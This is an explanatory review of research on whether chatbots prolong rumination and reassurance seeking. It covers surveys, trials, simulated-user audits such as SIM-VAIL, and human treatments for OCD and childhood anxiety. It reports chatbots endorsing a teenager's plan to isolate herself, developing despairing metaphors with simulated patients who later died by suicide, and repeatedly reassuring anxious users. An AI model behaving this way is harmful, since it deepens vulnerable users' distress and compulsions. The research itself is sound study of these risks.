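Surveys of larger groups can show who brings distress to chatbots, but they don't usually show what happens next. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in western Germany between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered the main question, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. This included 40% of patients with an anxiety disorder and 28% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses.

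Depression was about as common among users as non-users, at roughly 74% in both groups. The researchers didn't measure rumination. Although it is closely related to depression, you can't tell much from the diagnosis about who ruminates most in a clinic where three quarters of the patients are depressed.

A hundred patients described their experiences with chatbots in writing. One used a chatbot "to calm down when I ruminate too much". Another, when anxious, asked it what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether the cause could be cancer. Diel and colleagues interpret such questions about physical symptoms as reassurance seeking. They classified only one answer as dependence or compulsive use. That patient used the chatbot "really way too much" and wrote, "I give in more and more and don't stop at all." The others may not have had this problem, or may not have thought to mention it when asked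 about good and bad experiences in general.

The survey also shows that people don't necessarily stop using a chatbot when it fails to help. Of the 82 patients who had turned to one in a personal crisis and found it unhelpful, 65 had used a chatbot for their mental health weekly or daily in the previous three months. They resemble the patients with health anxiety who sought reassurance every day even though only half felt better for it, but there are more ordinary explanations. A chatbot may be no use in a crisis but good at explaining a diagnosis, and some of the crises may have happened after most of the reported use.

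Diel and colleagues had no separate results for OCD, and their breakdown of diagnoses includes only three patients with hypochondriacal disorder. They suggest that anxious patients might use chatbots for reassurance, for company in their worrying, or to avoid other people. They leave the question of whether this reinforces the anxiety to future research.

### Rumination and dependence on AI

Bo Hu and two colleagues ran one of the few surveys to measure rumination itself. Hedrih (2023), in *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent*, summarises their results from 516 Chinese users of conversational AI, which includes voice assistants such as Siri. People who ruminated more also reported more problematic use, meaning excessive use that resembles an addiction and disrupts daily life. The data fitted a model in which socially anxious people become lonely, loneliness makes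 them ruminate, and rumination leads to problematic use.

The researchers measured everything at the same time, so the order of the chain is an assumption. Heavy use could instead make people lonelier and give them more to ruminate about. The questionnaires may also overlap. One sign of problematic use was spending a lot of time thinking about conversational AI, and people who ruminate a lot may spend more time thinking about most things.

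The link between social anxiety and problematic use was stronger in people who felt that the AI had a mind of its own. These people may also find a chatbot's reassurance more convincing, because it feels more like another person's judgement than like reassuring themselves. If so, the same chatbot could affect two users quite differently. The survey had no questions about reassurance, so this is a guess.

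Several other surveys have linked distress to dependence on AI. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, dependence correlated at .34 with anxiety and .32 with depression. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* (Chen, Miao and Yang, 2026) found that the main predictors of dependence among 1,258 university students were social anxiety and using AI for social contact or to escape from problems. But a student can feel dependent on AI because she can't write an essay without it, which has little to do with repeatedly asking whether a mole is cancerous.

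People also describe their own motives unreliably. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet among the 244 users who shared their complete chats, more than 80% of the sessions focused on emotional and social support. Someone who says they use a chatbot for entertainment or out of curiosity may therefore also be bringing it their troubles, and researchers who rely on questionnaires could miss much of the rumination and reassurance seeking.

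In the same study, people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with the characters had lower well-being, although opening up to other people is usually associated with higher well-being. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for people, or people with serious problems may have more to confide. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Whether the distress or the chatbot comes first

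Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by surveying the same people more than once. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI in 3,843 Chinese adolescents (average age 13) in a spring term and again in the autumn term. One of the five items on dependence was about having tried and failed to cut down on AI use.

Adolescents who were more depressed or anxious in spring tended to be more dependent on AI by autumn, even after adjustment for their initial dependence. The standardised effects were small, at .10 for depression and .08 for anxiety. Dependence in spring did not significantly predict either depression or anxiety in autumn (both effects were .02). Using AI to escape problems or feel less alone accounted for part of the link from distress to later dependence, but using it for information or entertainment did not.

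Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about dependence on AI is unnecessary for now. However, they date the two surveys to the spring and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. They also say they gave the pupils a definition of AI that mentions both ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot released in 2023, so either the dates or the quoted definition must be wrong. If the dates are right, most of the pupils were probably thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, which could hardly have held a long conversation about a quarrel with a friend.

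For *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026), Liu, Gu and Shi surveyed 1,451 students at two Chinese universities in January, March and June 2026. Their measure of dependence covered feeling insecure without AI and relying on its reassurance, as well as worries about competition and being replaced. That measure is more relevant to loops of rumination and reassurance seeking than a scale adapted from smartphone addiction.

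Students who were more dependent on AI in January were, if anything, slightly less anxious in June, with a correlation of about −.1. They were also slightly less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings in March. Once the researchers accounted for this avoidance, dependence had no significant link with anxiety. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that some students who rely on AI may be tackling their work with its help instead of avoiding it.

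Liu and colleagues measured anxiety only in June, so they don't know whether anyone had become more or less anxious since January. Both their study and the one of adolescents count against the idea that dependence on AI, broadly defined, makes young people much more anxious within a few months. But neither rules out harm to the much smaller group who ask for reassurance compulsively. If 5% of students did this and became more anxious, while the other 95% mainly used AI for coursework, the average anxiety of the whole group would barely change.

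Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, conclude from a wider review that psychological symptoms precede heavy use of AI more consistently than they follow it. This adds little independent support, because the only study they describe that followed adolescents over time in this way is the one by Huang and colleagues. Nagata, Hur and colleagues also write that researchers have focused almost entirely on depression and anxiety and have paid little attention to OCD.

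*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which had a longer follow-up, points the other way. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about their own Replika, a companion chatbot, and compared their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They also compared these users with similar people who used ChatGPT or a voice assistant, or had never posted about AI. After joining, the Replika users' posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expressions of grief and more interest in other people.

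The comparison groups make this study stronger than a simple survey, but a first post in a forum is not the same as a first conversation with a chatbot. People may have joined because something in their lives had just gone wrong, which would explain both their chatbot use and their darker posts. Replika is designed to be a friend or partner, so the results may not apply to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a scratch on a car. The researchers counted themes in people's language, not how often people returned to the same problem.

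### What experiments have measured

In an experiment, researchers decide who uses a chatbot, so differences between the groups are less likely to reflect who was already distressed. According to PsyPost, Meilan Hu and her colleagues in Singapore tested the immediate effect of venting. They asked 150 students to spend ten minutes telling a chatbot about a recent irritation and ten minutes writing about one in a Word document. The students did the two sessions a week apart, in random order.

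The students felt less angry and frustrated after using the chatbot than after writing alone, but no less sad. The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a friend. The result also doesn't show whether venting to a chatbot helps people get over a problem or keeps it going by rewarding them for talking about it, because they should feel better afterwards in either case. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the students a few days later whether the irritation still bothered them and whether they had wanted to vent about it again.

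A much longer trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025, followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any topic they chose. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

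The comparison of topics is more reliable because the researchers assigned them to participants at random. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. So talking about personal matters every day does not seem to lead automatically to dependence. The trial did not measure rumination or reassurance seeking. Because every group used a chatbot, it also couldn't show how people would have fared without one.

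Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults, none in psychiatric treatment, to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used a therapy chatbot, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them three times a week for at least ten minutes each time, and the third only filled in questionnaires. The table shows how much the two chatbot groups changed compared with the third, in standard deviations.

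| Outcome | ChatGPT | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Anxiety | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Well-being | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Only the two reductions in depressive symptoms were statistically significant, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. The other differences were also favourable, so there was no sign in the trial that talking to ChatGPT about problems makes people worse on average. Some of the benefit may have come from expectations, because participants knew which group they were in. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and Kuta and colleagues did not correct it for the number of tests.

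The trial's schedule limits what it can show about loops more than these weaknesses do. Participants had nine conversations over three weeks because the study required them, whereas someone in a loop might ask nine questions in one evening, each at the moment when the doubt becomes unbearable. According to the theory, relief at that moment makes them more likely to ask again. Scheduled conversations leave many worries to fade without an answer, so they might even work against a loop. The trial therefore supports occasional conversations about problems but can't show what happens when people use the same chatbot without limits.

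Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They reduced depressive symptoms by an average of 0.40 standard deviations but had almost no effect on anxiety, with an average reduction of 0.03. Eight of the trials measured anxiety, and the plausible range for the average effect ran from a reduction of about 0.15 to an increase of about 0.09, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

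The trials do not support the idea that chatbots fail to help anxious people because their reassurance feeds a need for certainty. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from a prepared set, so most could not have produced a new, tailored answer to each doubt as ChatGPT does. For the same reason, the result cannot show that general-purpose chatbots are safe for anxious people. Kuta and colleagues also found a significant reduction only in depressive symptoms, in a trial of a newer kind of chatbot, but their estimate for anxiety was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

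### The missing study

To find out whether a chatbot's replies prolong rumination or reassurance seeking, researchers would have to vary how the chatbot responds and measure rumination or compulsions over several weeks. No such study appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest is the three-week trial that varied how far the chatbot agreed with people, which lasted long enough for habits to form. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from that trial but did not measure how much participants ruminated or whether they asked the same question twice.

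The missing study would recruit people who already take the same worries to a chatbot repeatedly, including some with OCD or health anxiety. Half, chosen at random, would use a version that answers every repeated question, as many chatbots do now. The other half would use one that answers the first time, then stays friendly but offers no new reassurance or analysis. A third group that agreed to avoid chatbots would allow both versions to be compared with what people do without one, such as asking a spouse or lying awake.

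Each week, participants would fill in a questionnaire such as the Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire, and those with OCD would also complete a measure of their compulsions. Several times a day, participants would rate on their phones how strongly they felt the urge to seek reassurance. With their permission, the researchers would also check the chats for worries that kept coming up. They would need to ask about reassurance from search engines, other chatbots and relatives too. Otherwise, they might think someone had recovered when that person had only started asking a relative instead.

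The study would have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. The groups in the trial by Kuta and colleagues had 43 to 60 people, which in a simple comparison is enough to reliably detect only differences nearly twice as large. The study would also need to last at least a month or two, because people may at first ask for reassurance more often when a chatbot withholds it.

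Assigning people with OCD to use a chatbot that may prolong their symptoms raises an ethical problem, but the participants would already be using such a chatbot at home. Researchers could monitor them for deterioration, which nobody does when they ask the same questions alone. The researchers would also need to keep the model unchanged throughout the study.

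## What chatbots do when tested with simulated users

Researchers can test how a chatbot answers distressed people by writing the messages in advance, but scripted messages can't react to the chatbot's replies. Many researchers therefore have a second language model play the person and a third score the conversation, much as Dohnány and colleagues did when they simulated a paranoid employee. The second model gets a description of the person, such as a woman with OCD who wants a guarantee that nothing bad will happen, and the third scores the chatbot's replies against clinical criteria.

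Simulated users let researchers put the same difficult cases to every chatbot without exposing a patient to harm. But a simulated user has no anxiety that could drop after an answer and return twenty minutes later. The tests can therefore show whether a chatbot goes along with rumination or reassurance seeking, but not whether this prolongs the cycle in a real person.

### How SIM-VAIL works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a large test of chatbots with simulated users. The researchers looked for conversations in which ordinary support, such as sympathy or agreement, reinforces the process that keeps a person ill.

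Each of the 30 simulated user profiles combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six things a user might want from a chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The users wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, reassure them or excuse their avoidance, become someone they could depend on, support a risky plan, play down their symptoms, or glorify them. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations.

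Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. In the profile closest to Tomas, it was told to ask for "certainty, guarantees, and repeated confirmation whenever doubt reappears". It was also told to draw out unsafe replies while staying in character, so these conversations were probably harder than typical ones. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns (a turn is one message and one reply). The median was eight turns.

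A related model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 scales, including overall concern and taking part in cycles of avoidance and reassurance. Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately.

To check the turn scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings of concern correlated at .49 with the model's, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at .41. The model's ratings therefore agreed with a doctor's at least as well as another doctor's did, but neither agreement was very close. The doctors found 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine. Most of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and his scores agreed more closely with the model's (.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

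### Low scores for OCD and reassurance

The main results do not fit the worry about reassurance loops very well. Concern was highest for simulated users with psychosis and mania, lower for those with depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for those with OCD. It was also lower when users wanted reassurance or quick relief than when they wanted anything else. Even xAI's Grok 4, which had the worst overall score, behaved much like the other chatbots when the simulated user had OCD.

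The chatbots did worse with two of the OCD profiles than their average for OCD suggests. In one, labelled "dependence", the user tells the chatbot how calming its reassurance is and hints at needing to check in whenever anxiety rises. This profile resembles Hailey, the patient who turned to ChatGPT whenever she felt uncertain. In the other, labelled "risky action", the user asks for help making checking or cleaning rituals more efficient. Helping with either would be accommodation, and these two profiles are the closest to a long-running loop.

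A statistical analysis of all 13 scales also showed that the kind of harm differed between users. It leaned towards stigma and harm to other people for users with psychosis or mania, and towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance for those with OCD, depression or insecure attachment. Theories of reassurance seeking predict this pattern, but the difference in kind accounted for only 8.5% of the variation in scores, while a general difference between better and worse conversations accounted for 62%.

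Concern also rose as conversations went on, though more slowly with OCD than with psychosis or mania. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that language models performed worse when simulated therapy conversations were longer and when patients' symptoms were more severe.

The turn scores in SIM-VAIL can't capture repetition because Sonnet 4.5 scored each message and reply separately. If a chatbot gave the same comforting answer five times, each would get about the same score. The rise means that later replies looked worse when judged individually. Opus 4.5 rated whole conversations, and the low scores for OCD come from its ratings, so repetition within ten turns could have counted against the chatbots in those scores.

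Those low scores also depend on what counts as a safe reply. The doctors' instructions listed excessive reassurance as a concern, but their example of a safe reply is reassuring. In it, someone fears that unwanted thoughts about stabbing a girlfriend reveal a secret wish to do it. The chatbot replies that being so distressed "suggests the opposite", explains that such thoughts are treatable, and recommends a therapist. This would be a good answer the first time, but if the person asked again every evening, the same answer could be part of a compulsion.

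Chatbots did much worse in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), which tested how they respond to avoidance. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support six bad ideas, which they did in 19 of 60 cases. All ten opposed trying cocaine, but nine backed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Some offered to draft a letter explaining the plan to her parents.

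Cocaine is obviously dangerous, but a month alone can sound like self-care, and several chatbots praised the girl for being "mature" or "strong". Clark chose the chatbots and the ideas, pressed for a clear answer, and praised the chatbots for being supportive, so real users might get such approval less often. Still, his result suggests that a low score for reassurance in SIM-VAIL doesn't mean chatbots will resist every form of accommodation.

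### Rewriting one reply

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether changing a single reply would alter the rest of a conversation. In roughly 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern. They had Sonnet 4.5 rewrite that reply to be less validating and, where appropriate, to slow the conversation down or set a limit. They then continued each conversation twice with the same chatbot and simulated user, once from the original reply and once from the rewrite.

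After the rewrite, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning. Over the next five replies, concern was about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference did not clearly fade. Replacing one bad reply can therefore make later ones slightly better.

In a separate test, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply to make the user sound less certain and more open to help. This had a much stronger effect on the reply. How the user asks therefore seems to matter more than what the chatbot said one turn earlier, although a company can't rewrite its users' messages.

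The experiment provides little evidence about reassurance loops in particular. Conversations with OCD users scored low, so few of them probably reached the threshold of 7. The simulated user also had to continue the conversation after the safer reply. A real person who didn't get the answer they wanted might ask more insistently, try another chatbot or end the conversation.

### How a simulation came to blame co-rumination

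Steenstra and colleagues ran much longer conversations over multiple sessions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate patients with alcohol use disorder. After each message from the chatbot acting as therapist, Gemini updated ten ratings of the patient's inner state, such as hopelessness and craving for alcohol. Between sessions, it wrote a journal entry about the patient's week and determined whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse, a quarrel or a suicide attempt.

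The researchers compared ChatGPT, the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a therapy that helps people find their own reasons to change. For comparison, other simulated patients read a government booklet about drinking or talked to a deliberately cruel chatbot. The researchers ran 30 courses of treatment for each of the six options, with up to four weekly sessions per course. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide. Every patient assigned to the cruel chatbot left after one session.

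The table omits the cruel chatbot. "Severe breakdowns" are moments when a patient lost touch with reality or severely dissociated, meaning they felt detached from themselves or their surroundings. "Adverse outcomes" are bad events between sessions.

| Simulated patients' treatment | Severe breakdowns | Adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without therapy instructions | 7 | 217 |
| Gemini with therapy instructions | 2 | 262 |
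| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 13 | 268 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 12 | 362 |
| Booklet | 4 | 489 |

Steenstra and colleagues did a "rapid thematic analysis" of the sessions in which the breakdowns occurred and concluded that co-rumination was the main driver. Their examples all come from Character.AI. Besides the flooded mine, they include a patient who describes his mind as a torture machine kept running by his life. The chatbot accepts the image and develops it with him, until he asks whether the only way to stop one machine is to stop the other. In another exchange, the chatbot tells a patient who feels like a broken tool that he is going to break again. The simulated patient died by suicide after that session.

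These replies are alarming, and they elaborate on the patient's despair without offering a way out. But the researchers did not report how often the chatbots replied this way in sessions without a breakdown. If the chatbots dwelt on bleak metaphors just as often with patients who stayed well, co-rumination would not explain why some patients broke down and others didn't.

The idea also came up when nine clinicians and students read transcripts to judge how realistic the patients were, rating them 3.8 out of 5 on average. One thought a chatbot had done a lot of reflecting "when there could have been some redirecting". Another said that two AIs got "stuck in a loop with one another". The paper presents this remark both as a complaint about artificial dialogue and as evidence of co-rumination. The complaint matters because a human patient might have dropped the metaphor long before the model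 playing one did.

The booklet's results are another reason for caution. A booklet can't co-ruminate, and its readers had fewer breakdowns than Character.AI's patients, as the explanation predicts. But they had more than twice as many adverse outcomes as the patients who talked to ChatGPT without therapy instructions. Almost any conversation may be better than just reading. The simulated patients may also have tended to get worse unless someone intervened, and real people with a drinking problem may not get worse at the same rate.

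### Replies to 360 requests for reassurance

Only one of these tests focuses on reassurance seeking. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, is based on the theory of the reassurance loop. However, each model received one message and gave one reply, so the test does not cover a whole loop.

Wang collected about 1,900 Reddit posts with phrases such as "please reassure me" and "my doctor said but". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 959 of them as reassurance seeking, and its labels agreed well with those of three people who classified a sample of 100. Wang then chose 360 posts, divided equally among threats to health or safety, decisions, and worries about relationships or self-worth. Four models replied to all 360: GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B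 and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

GPT-5.4 also checked the replies for four behaviours that could keep the cycle going and four that could help someone break it. A reply could contain several of each.

| Share of replies in which the model ... | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could feed the cycle** | | | | |
| gave more certainty than it could justify | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
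| told the user what to think or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| invited more analysis or discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| confirmed a fearful or self-critical belief | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| **Could interrupt the cycle** | | | | |
| admitted uncertainty or its own limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| helped the user reach their own judgement | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| pointed out the pattern of seeking reassurance | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
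| directed the user towards coping with distress | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

Qwen and Gemma usually gave a firm answer and stopped there. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave less definite answers but were much more likely to invite the user to continue. A firm answer may be the greater risk for someone like Tomas, while an invitation to continue may be the greater risk for someone like Daniel.

In one exchange, a simulated 21-year-old who is terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asks GPT-5.4 for reassurance that thinking about the disease can't cause it. GPT-5.4 says that it can't, recommends one visit to a doctor, and correctly explains that reassurance helps only briefly before health anxiety "comes back and asks for more". But it then offers to go through the person's symptoms and help work out whether they fit anxiety better than ALS, which invites the person to seek more reassurance.

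All four models were most likely to confirm a fearful or self-critical belief when the worry was about relationships or self-worth. The models were most likely to tell users what to do when the question was about a decision. When the worry was about a threat to health or safety, they suggested coping more often but still gave a lot of certainty.

These figures seem to contradict SIM-VAIL, in which reassurance caused the least concern. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Opus 4.5 gave high scores for strong and repeated reinforcement of reassurance seeking, while Wang counted even mild instances. By Wang's standard, a sensible follow-up question can count as reinforcement. Wang's thesis also doesn't compare these responses with responses to ordinary requests for advice, so the models may give firm answers to everyone.

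GPT-5.4 judged its own replies as well as those of other models, and nobody checked its judgements against human ratings. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models scored their own replies about 0.9 points lower for concern, on a ten-point scale, than other models did. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored its own replies too leniently, although it also rated itself the model most likely to prolong a conversation.

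### Return visits and memory

A ten-turn test could easily cover Tomas's conversation about the bump, but not his return the next evening. Each conversation in SIM-VAIL starts with no history, and the researchers reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the memory features or extra instructions that ordinary users may have. A chatbot that gave Tomas the same accurate, kind answer every night for a month could therefore get an excellent score each time.

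*VERA-MH* (2026), another mental health test with simulated users, also makes every conversation independent. Its developers found that early simulated users were unrealistically polite and thanked the chatbot at length, so they told the simulated users to leave if they didn't expect any more good information. Many then left in apparent frustration. People in a reassurance loop tend to keep asking when they have nothing useful left to learn, so the instruction may end a conversation at the point where a loop would begin.

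Simulated users may also reveal too much at once. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares them with real people who wanted help with ordinary tasks. Real users stated 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while general-purpose models playing users stated much more. Worried people may differ from people with a task, but the same tendency in simulations of them would hide the loop of doubt and reassurance. If a simulated Tomas mentioned the bump, the radio and the scratch in one message, the chatbot could deal with all three in one reply instead of facing a new doubt after each answer.

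Some newer tests are closer to what is needed. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) allows up to 20 exchanges, and its simulated teenagers can accept or push back against limits the chatbot sets. This is useful because people often keep seeking reassurance after a refusal.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates support over about 60 sessions with a chatbot that stores memories of the user, and introduces a crisis after session 30. Researchers could adapt this design to study rumination and reassurance seeking by having the simulated user raise the same worry every few sessions in slightly different words. They could then test whether the chatbot recognises the repeated worry and whether that changes its reply.

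### Newer models and companies' own tests

The nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL came out between May 2024 and September 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Among the nine, newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.0, the lowest possible, and GPT-5 came next with 3.0. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than GPT-5's original score.

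Today's models may therefore be less concerning overall than SIM-VAIL's averages suggest. It is less clear that they give less reassurance, because the newer models in Wang's test offered too much certainty in most of their replies.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models and collected 35,055 replies about 19 cases, including one of OCD. Each prompt was a single message asking what the model would recommend, so the test can't show whether a model that recommends exposure and response prevention would still reassure the same person an hour later that the stove is off.

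AI companies also publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many poor responses remained.

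With the October update, OpenAI introduced two sets of tests, "Mental Health" and "Emotional Reliance". The first covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the second covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Language models grade the replies, and the main score is the share that do not break the company's rules. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added both sets to its standard pre-launch safety review. Someone who asks 30 times in an evening whether the stove is off may have no delusions and no attachment to ChatGPT, so a model could do well on both sets and still answer all 30 times.

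## What interrupts these loops between people

When a patient asks 30 times in an evening whether the stove is off, a therapist tries to stop the answers without simply refusing to give them. She explains how answering sustains the doubt, agrees with the patient on what to do instead, and often coaches the family too. Researchers have tested such methods for OCD, childhood anxiety and rumination, but the quality of the trials varies widely.

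### Facing the fear without the ritual

In exposure and response prevention, Tomas and his therapist would begin with two lists. The first contains situations that set off his fear, each rated from 0 to 100 for how frightening he expects it to be. A quiet road in daylight might get 30, the street outside a primary school 60, and the crossing at dusk 85. The second contains everything he does to get rid of the doubt, such as turning back, inspecting the bumper, checking the local news and asking Ana.

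They start with a drive that he finds hard but manageable. He states his prediction beforehand, drives the road once and then doesn't do anything on the second list. The therapist doesn't tell him that he hit no one, because that would be more reassurance. At the next session they compare his prediction with what happened. He then repeats the drive and works his way up the first list, doing much of the practice on his own between sessions.

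In the theory of inhibitory learning, the old fear remains alongside the new expectation of safety, so it can return on an unfamiliar road or after a long break. Therapists try to prevent this by varying the practice, for example by having Tomas drive in the rain, with the radio on, or alone. They also remove anything else that could explain a good outcome. If Ana always sits beside him, he may learn only that the crossing is safe when she is in the car.

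Some fears are impossible to disprove. Tomas will never get proof that nobody was lying in the road, and a person who fears having caught a slow disease from a door handle could wait 20 years for an answer. In such cases the therapist tests a different prediction, usually that the person can't bear not knowing.

Patients tend to improve a good deal, though many keep some symptoms. *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders* reviews five trials with 290 OCD patients, in which researchers rated symptoms from 0 to 40. The groups that received exposure averaged 22 to 29 points before treatment and 10 to 17 afterwards. Cognitive therapy, which works mainly on how patients interpret their intrusive thoughts, did about as well. So the success of exposure doesn't prove that it works through competing expectations.

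*Australian Clinicians’ Capabilities, Opportunities, and Motivations in Implementing Exposure and Response Prevention* cites a meta-analysis of ten trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for young people, in which 57% reached remission. Veeger, Stapersma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, report that about 40% either don't respond to therapy or medication, or drop out early. Others refuse to start because they are too anxious.

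Reid, Fineberg and colleagues (2021), in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder*, complain that many of the trials were too small, ignored the medication patients were taking, mixed different techniques, or compared treatment only with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so such comparisons can make a therapy look better than it is.

### Teaching parents to stop accommodating

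A patient has to be willing to do exposure, but Eli Lebowitz, a psychologist at the Yale Child Study Center, developed a programme that works even if the child refuses to see a therapist. In this programme, Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), the therapist meets only the parents, and the parents change only their own behaviour.

Parents first learn to make what the programme calls a supportive statement, in which they accept that the child is afraid and express confidence that the child can cope. *Parent Roadmap* (Ruths, Fasteau and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides for parents of children with OCD, gives the example of Jane, who is terrified that something bad will happen at night. Her parents have to complete a checklist at bedtime and start again if they get anything wrong. One night she also asks her father to sleep on her floor.

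The slides offer five possible replies to Jane. "Absolutely not" is a refusal, "You just need to go to sleep" dismisses her fear, and "Nothing bad will happen if I leave" is reassurance. "You're really scared tonight" accepts the fear but doesn't express confidence that she can cope with it. Only the last reply does both, beginning "I know you're worried about being on your own" and ending "I'm sure you can handle this."

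The parents practise such statements before they withdraw anything. Veeger and colleagues describe the usual course of 12 weekly sessions, in which the parents keep a diary of everything they do to accommodate the anxiety, then pick one item to change. With the therapist they write a detailed plan of who will do what and when, and they tell the child about it in a letter. Jane's parents might write that they know how frightening bedtime is, and that from Monday they will go through the checklist once and not repeat it. If this goes well, they choose a second item.

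Children don't always take such letters calmly. The programme has extra sessions on outbursts, in which parents learn to delay their response instead of arguing and to recruit relatives or friends as supporters. In another session, on children who threaten to harm themselves, parents learn to take the threat seriously without abandoning the plan.

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, tested the programme with 124 children aged 7 to 14 who had anxiety disorders. They randomly assigned 64 to SPACE, in which therapists saw only the parents, and 60 to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists treated only the child. The trial was designed to test whether SPACE worked at least roughly as well as the child's own therapy, and it did, according to anxiety ratings by independent evaluators,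 parents and the children themselves.

According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020), about 60% of children no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment with either SPACE or therapy. With SPACE, 87.5% improved significantly, compared with 75.5% with therapy. About a fifth of the children didn't complete all the sessions and assessments.

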